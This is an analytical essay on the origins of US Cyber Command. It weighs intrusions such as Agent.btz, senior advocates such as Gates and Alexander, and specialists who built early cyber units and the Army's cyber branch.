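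South Korea had a plausible shock, because attackers had knocked government and bank websites offline in July 2009. Colombia and Spain are harder to explain, since no breach of their military networks comparable to Agent.btz had become public. Estonia is hard to explain for the opposite reason, because it suffered the most famous cyberattack of the period but did not open a military cyber command until 2018. NATO established a cyber defense center there in 2008, but Estonia had proposed it in 2004, well before the attack.

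These cases suggest that a country can build a cyber command without a shock of its own, and that a severe shock doesn't always lead to one quickly. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments hide breaches of military networks, and Colombia or Spain may have had one that outsiders never heard about. The two countries may also have copied the United States, in which case an American shock could have contributed to their commands.

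Blessing focuses more on what happens after a military starts building a cyber force. Some militaries make wide-ranging changes and alter little later, while others make a long series of smaller changes. He argues that the size of the military helps explain the difference, and treats the United States as a case of incremental change in a large organization. A single shock is a poor explanation for a process that took 12 years to produce Cyber Command and another eight to make it a full combatant command.

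### Small shocks and frustrated champions

Defenders of the shock account can reply that small shocks accumulate, because each intrusion convinces a few more officials that change is needed and leaves behind some new staff or equipment. There is then less resistance to change after the next one. After Solar Sunrise, for example, the Army told its networking command to develop ways of detecting intruders. In 1997 the Joint Staff spent months looking for someone to take charge of network defense. By 2008 the responsible organizations existed, and the deputy secretary of defense heard about that year's infection within hours.

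The problem with accumulation as an explanation is that it could account for a reorganization at almost any date. Lynn wrote that outsiders scanned American networks millions of times a day. With so many attempts, some worrying break-in would have preceded any decision the Pentagon made.

A more convincing reply is that the harder reorganizations followed intrusions. Creating the task force in 1998 and putting NSA's director in charge of a merged command in 2009 were harder because they gave outsiders more power over networks that others wanted to control. Both came within a year of an intrusion that alarmed senior officials. Between 1999 and 2005, the Pentagon made easier changes, moving the task force from one command to another, giving it the attack mission and then taking that mission away. These changes mostly rearranged existing units, and no particular break-in seems to have prompted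 them.

The careers of the officials who championed reorganization fit this pattern. Minihan's warnings and Campbell's recommendations had little effect until Solar Sunrise made creating the task force urgent. Alexander's case for linking network defense to NSA's intelligence became much stronger after his own analysts found Agent.btz. These are just two cases, but they suggest that officials may need a shock to reorganize only when someone powerful objects.

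Shocks seem to change little when no official is pushing for reorganization. Around the time of the Gulf War, Dutch teenagers broke into a Pentagon computer system for managing military supplies and offered to sell Saddam Hussein their services for $1 million. Iraq did not take up the offer, but doing so could have disrupted supplies to American troops. The breach was arguably more dangerous than Agent.btz, yet it produced no joint organization, perhaps because nobody at the Pentagon had a plan for one.

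## The case that specialists below the top drove it

The champion and shock accounts both focus on what finally made a defense secretary or a chairman of the Joint Chiefs act. Some scholars think these accounts start too late. They argue that senior officers came to see breaking into computers, or keeping intruders out of them, as a job for a fighting command because mid-level officers and technical experts had spent years changing what the military counted as warfighting. In their view, superiors mostly ratified that change.

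### Winning over the warfighters

Slayton argues in *Making Cyber Warriors Emerge* that the Pentagon created much of the danger it faced from computers. She objects to histories in which dangerous technology arrives from outside and the military reacts to it. The Pentagon had roughly 500 microcomputers in 1980 and more than 36,000 in 1985, most of them without built-in security. The specialists who ran and tested such machines were well placed to notice the problem, but combat officers regarded their work as support.

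She explains how these specialists gained influence using an unusual definition of expertise. She treats it as a relationship between people who claim special knowledge and people who lack it, rather than as knowledge that someone has. Experts therefore have authority only if others find them convincing, and that depends on those people's culture. Many people in India respect Ayurvedic doctors, for example, while many in the West would call them quacks. In the American military, the specialists had to convince combat officers, who gave the most respect to whatever seemed essential to fighting.

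Specialists therefore looked for evidence that a combat officer would accept. Exercises such as Eligible Receiver let commanders see their own headquarters fail, and counts of incidents drew attention to break-ins that might have gone unnoticed. Specialists also compared network operations to conventional combat. In 1995 Major Andrew Weaver, a weapons operator by background who was writing doctrine at Air Force headquarters, argued that attacking a telephone exchange's software could have the same result as bombing the exchange, with more certainty and at less cost. He described information as a "realm" for operations, like the air. The secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff both signed the foreword to his paper. The comparison gave pilots a reason to care about networks, but it made network attacks sound more reliable than they were. Hayden's operators later found that a routine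 upgrade to a target's system could undo months of work.

An argument that persuades one audience can fail with another. In 1994 William Gravell, a Navy captain, set up an information warfare division on the Joint Staff and began urging private companies to protect the systems the military relied on. He found that companies, their lawyers and their stockholders did not want to hear that they were engaged in "warfare." A colleague from NSA suggested the phrase "information assurance," and by 1995 the division had changed its name. Inside the military, however, the new phrase could sound more like managing technology than fighting.

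Who made the argument mattered too. The plan for the 1998 task force had 19 posts, ten of them for operations, five for intelligence and only four for communications. Campbell thought it was better to start with people whom combat officers already trusted and then teach them the technical side. That makes sense if a computer security office has to persuade pilots and infantry officers to follow its instructions.

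This theory explains how specialists persuaded people, but it is less informative about rank. Several who made the case, including Minihan and Campbell, were generals or admirals, and Slayton herself credits "key leaders" in the intelligence, communications and combat communities. To see what lower-ranking people could achieve, we need cases in which they took the initiative.

### The 609th Information Warfare Squadron

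Walter Rhoads, a fighter pilot who later commanded the Air Force's 609th Information Warfare Squadron, joined the planning staff of Tactical Air Command in 1991. He helped set up an office that let commanders include highly classified methods, such as computer attacks, in their war plans. When he briefed the general in charge of operations, the general told him to make it "information warfare," and Rhoads became head of a new branch.

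After the branch's plan to tie up Haiti's phone lines impressed Minihan, he and Rhoads argued for a permanent unit. Minihan wanted it to operate under the law on military operations, not the law on intelligence, so that it would count as a fighting unit. The idea moved up the chain of command with a general's help at each step. Rhoads briefed the head of Air Combat Command, who briefed the Air Force chief of staff.

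The squadron began work at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. The Atlantic Council dates its activation to September 1995. In *Claiming the Lost Cyber Heritage*, Jason Healey (2012) urges the Air Force to remember its past and calls the squadron probably the first combat cyber unit in the world. As an Air Force captain, Healey had reported that the services resisted letting the first task force work on preventing break-ins.

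The squadron started with very little technical knowledge. Weaver became operations officer, and he and Rhoads picked eight others. Only five of the ten had a background in computers or networks, and neither leader did. In April 1996 the members who needed it took a three-day networking course, which the squadron's official history calls "a huge success." The military's own courses were scattered around the country and only partly relevant, so the squadron bought commercial training that June and July.

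The squadron then spent much of its time on persuasion. Over two years it demonstrated its network monitoring equipment to hundreds of "distinguished visitors." According to Healey, it also invented the first INFOCON, a graded alert level for network defense that the military still used in 2012. In 1998, at an annual Air Force exercise called Blue Flag, the squadron's attackers downloaded the air tasking order before anyone had transmitted it. The attack was impressive, but a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, noted that the squadron's defenders had been no match for the attackers. A commander could reasonably have concluded that the danger was real and that the squadron could not yet protect against it.

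Air Force leaders decided that June to close the squadron to cut costs, and its history ends in June 1999. Most of its work went to what became the 67th Information Operations Wing, part of the Air Intelligence Agency in Texas.

The closure suggests that persuading particular leaders doesn't protect a unit for long. The secretary and the chief of staff who had signed Weaver's foreword both left office in 1997, and Minihan had moved on earlier. The squadron kept some sympathizers, including Major General John Casciano, who ran Air Force intelligence in 1996 and called information warfare "absolutely critical" to air operations. But it had no career field of its own, and no senior officer's standing seems to have depended on its survival.

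The case was only partly a failure. Moving the work to Texas may have been sensible, since the agency there had more technical people. The Air Force kept the mission but gave up a unit that answered to a combat commander. Over the next ten years, Rhoads held roles in every major joint cyber warfighting organization, so some of what he had learned outlived the squadron.

Healey thinks the Air Force forgot most of the rest. He quotes Rhoads, who around 1996 compared his unit to the first squadrons of biplanes, and the general in charge of the Air Force's new cyber organization, who in 2009 compared his own work to the days of the Wright brothers. These similar metaphors are weak evidence that nothing had improved in between, and Healey wanted the service to teach more of its cyber history. But the 609th's successors had to make some of its arguments again. In February 2007, a squadron based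 at Fort Meade joined Red Flag, a large air combat exercise. The Eighth Air Force described this as the first full integration of a network attack into Red Flag and praised the progress in getting such capabilities "advertised to the warfighters."

An Army unit with a less promising start did better than the 609th. In 1998 the Army told a signals intelligence company to develop network operations. Two years later it became Detachment Meade, with about three dozen people, only half of them technically qualified. This was the network warfare unit whose growth Alexander had encouraged before he took over NSA, and he was running the agency when the unit became a battalion in 2009. The detachment had a protector in Alexander as he rose through the ranks, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also helped by creating a demand for its work that the 609th never had.

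### Why the services disagreed

Neither the Navy nor the Army created a combat unit like the 609th in the 1990s. Sarah White's Harvard dissertation, *Subcultural Influence on Military Innovation* (2019), helps explain why. White argues that the communities within each service interpret a new technology through their own operational experience, which limits the options they consider. The effect is strongest when senior leaders give little clear guidance, because each community is then freer to act on its own ideas. The communities bargain with one another, and over time the service settles on an interpretation of the technology that fits its main mission and dominant culture.

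The services' early writing fits this pattern. Weaver, whose service was built around flying, described a new realm to fight in. Navy officers were more skeptical. Robert Gourley, a naval intelligence officer, wrote that people could no more fight in cyberspace than walk inside a Picasso painting. He valued information warfare for the insight it could give into an enemy's intentions, much as codebreaking had in the Second World War. The Navy's most influential idea, "network-centric warfare," was to use networks to make ships, submarines and aircraft work better together. The Army's 1996 field manual described a "global information environment" surrounding its operations but did not call information a domain like land or sea.

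The differences narrowed after cyber operations became a major joint activity, as White's theory would predict once guidance from above became clearer. This supports the champion account, since the specialists had the most freedom to shape doctrine when their leaders were paying the least attention.

Freedom did not guarantee results, either. *The Organizational Determinants of Military Doctrine* (White 2023) describes how the Army tried repeatedly over four decades, largely without success, to write a lasting doctrine on the role of information in conflict. The Army was not an obvious candidate to go further than the other services in recognizing cyber specialists.

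### The Army's cyber branch

In August 2014 the Army nevertheless made cyber a basic branch. Branches such as infantry and armor train their members, shape their careers and give them a strong professional identity. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* treats the decision as a puzzle because the Army usually fits new technology into the branches it already has. When tanks replaced horses, it turned the cavalry into the armor branch. The Army could have left cyber operations to the Signal Corps and military intelligence, where most of the skilled people worked. It could also have done what it did for space and created a functional area, a specialty that officers enter after starting in another branch.

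The Army also created its cyber branch unusually fast, about ten years after the military first defined cyberspace as a domain of war. It created its aviation branch almost four decades after the Air Force became independent in 1947.

The immediate pressure came from above. In 2010 Alexander, the new head of Cyber Command, asked the Army to send him its cyber forces. Andrew Hall, a colonel who later directed the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, recalled that the Army had no such force and that "we didn't know what General Alexander meant."

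Lonergan and Snyder argue that the answer came largely from a small group of "culture entrepreneurs," people who combine old and new ideas to change how an organization's members see themselves and their work. These officers came from the fringes of the signal and military intelligence branches, or from specialties such as space and information operations. They looked for assignments close to network operations, and many went on to teach or do research at West Point. They were writing in favor of a cyber branch as early as 2009. One of them, Gregory Conti, became the first director of the Army Cyber Institute.

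They tried "to make cyber things into Army things," as Hall put it. They wrote about maneuver and firepower in cyberspace and compared their work to field artillery. Some proposed a cyber version of Ranger School, the Army's grueling leadership course. Hall wanted officers to join the branch as new lieutenants and learn to lead small units, as infantry officers do. The group also insisted that cyber officers learn both attack and defense, because the Army would never train an infantry officer in only one.

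They took the same care with symbols. They wanted the branch to be called simply "Cyber," without "Corps," because that word appears in the names of support branches such as the Signal Corps. West Point faculty, without being asked, designed an insignia of crossed lightning bolts in a solid color, to resemble the crossed rifles of the infantry and the crossed cannons of the artillery. The branch's number, 17, put it between aviation at 15 and special forces at 18. The insignia mattered because officers wear it every day, and strangers use it to tell which kind of soldier they are meeting.

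Senior generals protected the group. General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, considered cyberspace essential to modern war. Lieutenant General Rhett Hernandez, the first head of Army Cyber Command, was one of the few generals who wanted to create a new branch rather than give the mission to an existing one. His successor, Edward Cardon, emphasized culture and had his officers read *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about children training for a war against aliens. The order that established the branch gave few details about how it should work, so the specialists could fill them in.

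### What the Army would not change

The entrepreneurs got most of what they wanted when they described cyber operations in the Army's own terms. The Army classed cyber as a combat arms branch, adopted the insignia and admitted lieutenants. The entrepreneurs had much less success with ideas borrowed from civilian hackers, who respect technical skill more than rank and learn by experimenting and breaking things.

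Some of the entrepreneurs' ideas were practical, such as matching people to technical jobs regardless of rank, letting junior officers challenge seniors who knew less, and allowing good programmers to spend a whole career programming. One officer said that someone who wanted "to sit there and code for 25 years" should be able to do so. But the Army promotes people or eventually makes them leave, and officers from other branches may sit on the boards that choose whom to promote. Technically skilled officers who rise therefore tend to move from technical work into command jobs.

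The Army had reasons for this. It trains officers to lead, and an officer who has never led soldiers may find it hard to win the trust of those who have. Conti acknowledged that the wider Army would have less respect for the people his preferred model produced. In one absurd episode of the dispute, a brigade commander made officers pass a test of mental and physical exhaustion, which they called the "hunger games," to join a cyber unit that some of them had helped build.

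Lonergan and Snyder conclude that the new culture remained poorly integrated. The Army still struggles to find technically qualified leaders for its cyber forces and to keep the people it has trained. Cyber specialists and combat officers can also have trouble understanding each other. In 2015 William Hartman, who commanded the Army's first offensive cyber brigade, said his people needed to "learn to speak infantry." The original group lost influence over time, and Conti came to doubt that the Army could ever accommodate a thriving cyber community. The branch resembles a combat arm but has only part of the standing of one, because it lacks the promotion path that Rosen considered essential.

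### How far the evidence goes

Lonergan and Snyder base their account on interviews with central figures, mostly conducted in 2022, along with those officers' earlier writings and interviews by Army historians. They present it as a theory-building case, which uses one example to develop an explanation that others can test. They chose the Army partly because it was the exception among the services.

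This method is good for recovering the reasoning behind a name or a badge, which official orders rarely record. It is less good for showing who caused the decision, because many of the witnesses are the specialists whose influence is in question. Their published articles are a useful check. Conti and his colleagues proposed much of the design in print before August 2014, and the Army adopted the combat symbols and early career start they proposed but rejected most of their personnel policies. That pattern is hard to explain if the specialists invented their role afterward.

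One success doesn't show how often such efforts fail, and at least one failed in the Navy. Admiral Michael Mullen, as chief of naval operations, commissioned a group of officers to study cyberspace, and in 2008 they recommended a community of cyber warriors equal to those who fight at sea. Mullen and his successor, Admiral Gary Roughead, both saw cyberspace as part of a larger problem of managing intelligence and information. The Navy's cryptologists, who thought network operations belonged to them, agreed. The Navy rejected the recommendation and did not create a separate career field for cyber until 2023, after Congress intervened.

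In the Air Force, bargaining between career communities decided who would staff the new cyber career field. Planners wanted it to draw on communications, intelligence, electronic warfare and space. Air Combat Command would not give up its electronic warfare officers, and the intelligence agency refused to transfer people to a field it did not control. Communications officers were eager to join because it would raise their status. In April 2010 the Air Force converted the entire communications field, more than 3,000 officers, into cyberspace officers, many of whom kept doing the same support work.

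### Champions of lower rank

The specialists fit most of the definition of a champion. They put time into a proposal, risked their reputations on it, had it ready before their leaders asked and described it in terms their leaders already valued. But they lacked access and needed generals to provide it. This account extends the champion explanation to lower ranks.

The specialist explanation becomes a rival when its supporters claim that the specialists led and the generals followed. Lonergan and Snyder call the branch a bottom-up effort, but in the same article they write that military leaders "largely drove the choice" to create it, and they name Alexander and Odierno as the most important. Both statements can be true if the generals decided to create a branch and the specialists decided what kind. But then "ratified" is too weak a word for what the generals did. Roughead could turn down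 a cyber community in the Navy, and Air Force leaders could close the 609th after its officers had spent years proving its worth.

The Army entrepreneurs also cannot have caused the larger reorganization, because Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command five years before the Army established its cyber branch. The Army created the branch partly because the new command needed people. Earlier specialists did make the reorganization easier by building units that the Pentagon could later combine.

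The specialists' account better explains what happened after a leader signed the order. Alexander could ask for cyber forces, but he could not decide alone what a cyber officer should know, which soldiers would want to become one or how other officers would treat them. The people who worked out those questions had thought about them for years, and the Army later had trouble keeping its cyber specialists largely because it did not take some of their advice.

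## Who and what created Cyber Command, 2008-2010

Robert Gates's decision to create Cyber Command is the best test of the three explanations because we can date the evidence of what he wanted before the Agent.btz infection and what he ordered afterward. He seems to have favored a new command before NSA found the infection. The infection mainly affected how soon he acted and probably helped NSA's director become the new command's leader.

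### From the first talks to the order

Pentagon officials were discussing a new cyber organization by February 2008, and Gates reviewed the question in May. On 2 October he said he preferred a sub-unified command under an officer of four-star rank, normally the highest in the American military. NSA's leaders learned of the infection three weeks later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2008 | Officials discuss reorganizing the military's cyber units |
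| May 2008 | Gates reviews the question |
| 2 October 2008 | Gates states his preference for a four-star sub-unified command |
| 24 October 2008 | NSA staff tell Alexander about the infection |
| 12 November 2008 | Gates places the defensive unit, JTF-GNO, under the offensive one, JFCC-NW |
| December 2008 | A panel recommends confining Strategic Command to nuclear matters |
| 23 June 2009 | Gates orders the creation of Cyber Command |
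| October 2009 | The command misses its first deadline for starting work |
| 21 May 2010 | The command begins operating |
| 31 October 2010 | The Pentagon declares it fully capable |

Warner was Cyber Command's historian, and most of the dates before November 2008 come from his research. His position gave him access to papers that outsiders couldn't see, but also some reason to prefer a story of careful planning to one in which the Pentagon reorganized in a hurry after an embarrassing failure.

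Another source also supports his account of the early talks. Three days after Gates signed the founding order, Shachtman (2009) reported in *U.S. Cyber Command* that defense circles had been discussing the move for more than a year. That means the discussion began no later than the first half of 2008, several months before anyone at NSA noticed the malware.

The evidence for the 2 October statement is thinner. The only known source is a staff form from April 2009, of the kind officials use to get proposals approved in the Pentagon. Whoever filled it in was describing something Gates had said six months earlier, and had a reason to make Gates's preference sound firm, since people are less likely to object to something the secretary already wants. But there was no obvious reason to move the date to before the infection. By April 2009 the infection was one of the best arguments for a new command,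 so a dishonest official would have gained more by linking Gates's statement to it.

Gates's stated preference does not show that he had decided to create the new command. Seven months after he stated it, on 7 May 2009, General Kevin Chilton told reporters that the Pentagon's leaders had not yet decided to create the organization and that his own staff were still exploring the idea, according to Air Force Magazine. Chilton was the head of Strategic Command and would oversee the new command. Gates may have made up his mind by then without announcing it.

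### When NSA found the intruder

If NSA found the malware after 2 October 2008, the infection can't have given Gates the idea.

According to Nakashima, NSA's analysts had investigated for only "a few days" when Alexander heard about the breach on 24 October, so they probably spotted the first signal in the week before. If they had discovered the breach before Gates's statement, they would have had to investigate for more than three weeks without telling their director.

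Chilton's public remarks that summer support the same conclusion. In *Land War Net Speech* (2008), given on 21 August, he told a military computing conference that the classified network was "pretty secure" and that "we haven't found any problems" on it. He was responsible for defending that network, and NSA found the malware there two months later. In November the Pentagon banned thumb drives and the press learned of the infection, and some accounts, including Air Force Magazine's *The Cyber Menace*, misdate the attack to that month.

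Someone in Washington may have heard of the malware before October, since it had reached a NATO government's computers in June. But the defense secretary probably would not have redesigned his cyber forces because of it before it reached his own networks.

So if the staff form has the right date, the infection almost certainly didn't produce Gates's preference. People who credit shocks can still point to earlier attacks, which probably made him more receptive. Before Agent.btz, foreign hackers had attacked the State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments as well as the Pentagon. In August 2008, during Russia's war with Georgia, Russian attacks disrupted the Georgian government's networks so badly that civilian experts had to step in to restore services. But that war began three months after Gates's review, and the other attacks explain the Pentagon's general worry better than they explain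 why it began discussing a new command in early 2008.

### What the infection changed

The infection had a much clearer effect on Gates's next decision. On 12 November, 19 days after Alexander learned of the breach, Gates gave JFCC-NW operational control over JTF-GNO. Inside Defense's *Gates directs realignment military cyberwarfare shops*, based on a copy of the memo, reported that the change took effect immediately. JTF-GNO's staff stayed in Arlington, Virginia, under the director of DISA, but they now answered to Alexander, NSA's director, at Fort Meade. Gates made this change by memo, whereas in 1998 the services had refused to let the first task force, JTF-GNO's predecessor, have operational control of their units.

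In *U.S. Cybersecurity Policy and the Role of U.S. CYBERCOM* (2010), a speech he made two weeks after the command opened, Alexander said Gates had ordered this realignment "as a result of a serious intrusion into our classified networks." He described the founding order of June 2009 as a separate step, meant to strengthen the new arrangement and simplify the chain of command. Newspapers treated the two decisions as one and reported that the intrusion had caused the merger. Alexander's narrower claim, that the intrusion led to the realignment, fits the dates better.

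The realignment mattered because it gave Alexander a trial period. When Gates signed the founding order, Alexander had run both attack and defense for seven months. By the time the Senate considered his nomination, he could list about 18 months of control over JTF-GNO among his qualifications. Anyone who wanted a different commander had to argue for replacing someone who was already doing the job.

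The infection seems to have had less influence on the command's rank and place in the hierarchy. In December 2008 a panel recommended confining Strategic Command to nuclear matters. The proposal was serious because the Air Force's accident with six nuclear warheads the year before had raised doubts about how much attention the military was paying to those weapons. If Gates had accepted it, the cyber units would have needed a new parent command or a full combatant command of their own. He instead kept them under Strategic Command, the arrangement he had preferred since 2 October, according to the staff form.

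Gates set out the details in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009). He directed Chilton to close JTF-GNO and JFCC-NW before the new command was declared fully capable. He said he would ask the president to make the director of NSA the new command's commander, with four-star rank. Fort Meade was the "preferred location." The director of DISA would lose his military command, but Gates planned to recommend that the DISA post keep its three-star rank.

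Gates justified this by citing the military's increasing dependence on networks and a "growing array of cyber threats." He didn't mention the infection, but that isn't strong evidence that it was unimportant to him, because the Pentagon was still keeping most of the details secret and sent the memo to dozens of offices.

The June 2009 timing may have had as much to do with the new president as with the infection. In late May, Obama announced the results of a 60-day cybersecurity review. Gates signed the order less than four weeks later and tied the command to the development of a new national strategy. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal existed by October 2008, the infection drew attention to the problem, and the new administration gave Gates a good opportunity to act.

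Gates reorganized the units before settling what the new command would do. Nakashima (2009), in *Gates Creates Cyber-Defense Command*, reported that the command would defend military networks and develop offensive weapons, and that Gates also wanted it ready to help protect civilian systems. Shachtman found that nobody in the military or the defense industry seemed sure what the command's job was. Gates gave Chilton until 1 September to submit a plan that answered such questions.

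### What Alexander did

Alexander had spent most of his career in intelligence. He had been Central Command's director of intelligence and the Army's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, and he had master's degrees in physics and electronic warfare, among other subjects. In *Advance Questions for Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, USA* (2010), his written answers to the Senate, he said he knew of no career intelligence officer who had led a combatant or sub-unified command. One former NSA director had gone on to head the Air Force, and another had gone on to head Pacific Command.

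The choice of Alexander was unusual. The Washington Times (2009) reported that some critics wanted combat officers in charge instead. That makes his appointment a more useful test of his influence than an obvious choice would have been.

Alexander had two main arguments for joining attack, defense and NSA. One was speed. NSA's intelligence about foreign hackers helps defenders only if it reaches the people who run American networks in time to block an attack. Alexander thought passing warnings between separate organizations took too long, so he wanted analysts and operators in one place under one commander. The command set up a single operations center at Fort Meade for this reason.

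He also argued that NSA's people were unsurpassed in this field. A separate general would have had to build a similar workforce or ask NSA for help every time something went wrong.

These arguments for putting NSA's director in charge are good, but they apply to only some of the threats, and most strongly to skilled foreign intruders. Alexander said in June 2010 that unauthorized users probed the Pentagon's systems about 250,000 times an hour. He also admitted that his people spent too much time on "relatively mundane problems," such as missing software updates and badly configured machines. Foreign intelligence does little to solve those problems. The Pentagon needed competent administrators and someone with the authority to make them act, and DISA or a separate commander could arguably have provided both.

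Alexander also tried to reassure people who feared that NSA would monitor civilian networks. He told a House committee in May 2009 that his agency did not want to run those networks, only to help the Department of Homeland Security protect them, according to press coverage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Cyber Command* (2009). A year later he went further and argued that placing the command beside NSA would protect privacy, because the agency's staff already worked under strict rules and several layers of oversight. The argument was clever but unlikely to persuade anyone who thought those rules had recently failed.

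Warner writes that Alexander advocated the command's creation. Nakashima writes, more precisely, that the infection gave Alexander a "platform" to argue that the new command should be able to use NSA's foreign intelligence, but that others had already been making that case. His best-documented arguments, in his House testimony, his answers to the Senate and his 2010 speech, also date from after the infection. He defended the design well in them, but they aren't evidence that he had persuaded Gates to prefer a new command by October 2008. He may have done so in private meetings, since he already commanded the attack unit and had an obvious interest in the subject.

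### The other candidates for credit

Chilton was Alexander's military superior and the command's most senior public advocate. *StratCom wants DoD cyber units joined* (Rolfsen, 2009) reports that in May 2009 he compared the military's cyber forces to an army, which does not separate its attacking and defending units in combat. He wanted one commander, reporting to him, for both cyber attack and defense.

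Nine months earlier Chilton had praised the old division of work between DISA and NSA. He had also said that attacking a network was "not an intel mission." He saw it as a combat operation that, like bombing, needed excellent intelligence. Both men wanted a merger, but Chilton wanted a combat headquarters with intelligence support, while Alexander thought the headquarters could not work unless it was beside NSA. Gates partly satisfied both by placing the command under Strategic Command and having NSA's director lead it.

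General James Cartwright's most important contribution came in 2005, when he led Strategic Command and put the attack unit under NSA's director. This link between NSA and the military's attack mission began partly as a way to cope with a staff shortage. Chilton said in his speech that Strategic Command had been given about eight major missions but no extra people, so Cartwright looked for existing organizations that could help. That arrangement let Gates put all the cyber forces under Alexander in 2008 without appointing anyone new. Cartwright was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs by then, but we don't know how hard he pressed for the merger, and he later objected to how much authority the new command sought.

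Mike McConnell has a more indirect claim. A press report discussed in emptywheel's *The Cyber Surge* (2009) credits him and General David Petraeus with championing cyberwarfare in Iraq in 2007. Early in 2008, Bush signed the directive behind McConnell's cybersecurity plan. *The Cyber Menace* reports that the directive set up a task force under McConnell to trace attacks on government systems and told the Pentagon to prepare plans for counterattacks. Officials who have to plan counterattacks soon need to decide who will carry them out, and the talks about a new organization were under way by February. The timing is consistent with the directive having led to the talks, but we have no direct evidence that it did.

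Outside study groups had less effect on the main choices. Alexander said in 2010 that a December 2008 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had laid the foundation for the Obama administration's cyber strategy. He was then a guest of the institute, whose president was John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense. The report came out after Gates had stated his preference and ordered the realignment, so it can't have caused either.

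Gates was interested in the subject before the infection. FCW's *Gates* (2014) reports that, while promoting his memoir that year, he recalled asking early in his time as secretary for a memo on when a cyberattack would count as an act of war. He also called NSA the "primary weapon in this conflict," but he said this five years after he had put the agency's director in charge, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2008.

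Warner writes that "modest operational successes" by JTF-GNO and JFCC-NW helped change Gates's mind in 2008, convincing him that one commander should lead both. If so, specialists below the top deserve some of the credit, because their work showed that the units were worth combining. But Warner doesn't name the successes, so his claim is hard to check, and success is an odd reason to reorganize two units. Perhaps Gates saw that they were useful separately and thought they would be more useful together.

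This evidence favors the champion account, but only if we include champions other than Alexander. Several senior officials wanted a merger, and the one with the authority to order it already preferred a particular form of merger before the infection.

### Why the command opened late

Gates wanted the command to start work by October 2009. It opened more than seven months late, mainly because he had chosen to have a four-star general lead it. A defense secretary can merge two headquarters on his own authority, but the Senate has to confirm a four-star general, which gave Congress a chance to delay the command.

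Senate staff wanted the command's purpose, powers and ties to existing agencies explained before they would schedule a hearing. Nakashima (2010), in *Pentagon computer-network defense command delayed by congressional concerns*, reported that they asked when an operation in cyberspace becomes an act of war, how far the Pentagon could go to defend its networks, and how the command would work with NSA. The last question was sensitive because of NSA's part in warrantless wiretapping under Bush. The Pentagon briefed congressional staff three times. Paul Kurtz, who had worked on cybersecurity in the Clinton and Bush administrations, said he didn't think anyone disputed the need for the command.

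In U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)* (2010), a memo to Gates, Chilton also blamed the confirmation process for the delay. But the memo cites an implementation plan dated 25 January 2010, almost five months after Gates's deadline for submitting one. The Pentagon may have been revising an earlier draft, but it probably still wasn't ready to answer all of the Senate's questions in the autumn of 2009.

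Chilton wrote the memo on 21 September 2010 to advise Gates against declaring the command fully capable on 1 October. He thought the command's headquarters staff were ready, but that it lacked the forces and legal authority to do everything Gates expected of it. He wanted the Pentagon to wait until the command could carry out its missions at acceptable risk.

The Pentagon declared full capability on 31 October, the last day allowed by Gates's original deadline. Chilton had called one set of rules for operating and defending networks the "necessary first step" toward giving Alexander adequate authority, but officials did not sign the order containing those rules until the following February. The Pentagon seems to have prioritized the deadline over Chilton's conditions.

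### If there had been no infection

Without Agent.btz, the Pentagon would probably still have created a cyber command. Gates already preferred one, and Chilton and Alexander both wanted attack and defense under one commander. Their reasons for combining the two did not depend on this malware. We are fairly confident in this judgment, but would be more confident if we had Gates's own words from October 2008.

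Without the infection, the command would probably have come later. Gates stated his preference a month before a presidential election, when he was busy and had good reason to think he would leave office in January. He could easily have left a reorganization to his successor. The infection gave him a reason to act in November, and once he had put both units under Alexander, the next administration would have had to work to separate them. Since Obama kept Gates, the delay might have been only a few months, but under another secretary it could have been a year or more.

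The headquarters would almost certainly have been at Fort Meade even without the infection. The attack unit was already there, and Chilton told reporters that JTF-GNO was due to move there under an unrelated government program for closing and relocating military bases.

It is harder to say who would have been in command. The record of Gates's October statement gives the commander's rank but doesn't show that Gates had chosen NSA's director. Without the infection, DISA's director would probably have kept the defensive unit longer, and Alexander would have had no trial period. Gates might still have picked Alexander, because NSA had the most skilled people and its director already ran attack operations. But a separate four-star officer would have been a more realistic possibility.

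### If Alexander had not been at NSA

Alexander argued for the command and then led it, but much of his advantage came from his office, which is a reason not to give him most of the credit. Any director of NSA in 2008 would have commanded JFCC-NW, because Cartwright had attached it to the post before Alexander arrived. The director would also have had the analysts, the foreign intelligence and a headquarters at Fort Meade.

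The Pentagon would therefore probably have created the command without him, at about the same time and in the same place. This is a little less certain than it looks, because NSA set up the team that later found Agent.btz in 2006, when he was director. Under someone else, the team might not have existed, and the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. In that case, its discovery would not have sped up the merger.

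Alexander's absence might have made more difference to the command's form. A director who cared mainly about collecting intelligence might have been content to support a separate commander, or opposed a merger that could draw attention to NSA's secret work. Chilton, who thought of network attack as a combat mission, could then have recommended an officer from outside intelligence. Gates's memo shows that he thought the jobs could be divided. It said that if the post of NSA director became vacant, the command's deputy would take over the command and NSA's deputy director would run the agency until a new officer arrived.

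A commander from outside NSA might even have opened the headquarters sooner, since the Senate's privacy concerns were largely about the agency. But he would have had to negotiate for the NSA help that Alexander could order. We can't be very confident about any of this, because we don't know who else would have been director or what Alexander said to Gates in private.

### If Gates had not been secretary

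Gates was harder to replace than Alexander. Several people could have argued for a merger, but it needed the defense secretary's signature, so another secretary would have had to agree to it.

Another defense secretary might well have agreed to a cyber command in the end. In a classified plan of October 2003, Donald Rumsfeld had said that the Pentagon should "fight the net" as it would a weapons system. He had concluded that only military organizations had the people and equipment to do this around the clock. That is most of the argument for a cyber command, although Rumsfeld's Pentagon then split attack and defense between two units. By 2008 both units reported to Strategic Command, and their commander soon came to favor a merger, so the pressure for one would have continued under a different secretary.

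Gates probably did affect the date. He had thought about the question for months before the infection, so he could order the realignment within three weeks. A secretary with no settled view might instead have asked for better security and commissioned a study. Gates also stayed in office when the presidency changed hands. A new secretary would have arrived in January 2009 with two wars to manage and would have had to learn the subject, choose a design and get the Senate to confirm a commander. That could easily have delayed the opening until 2011 or later.

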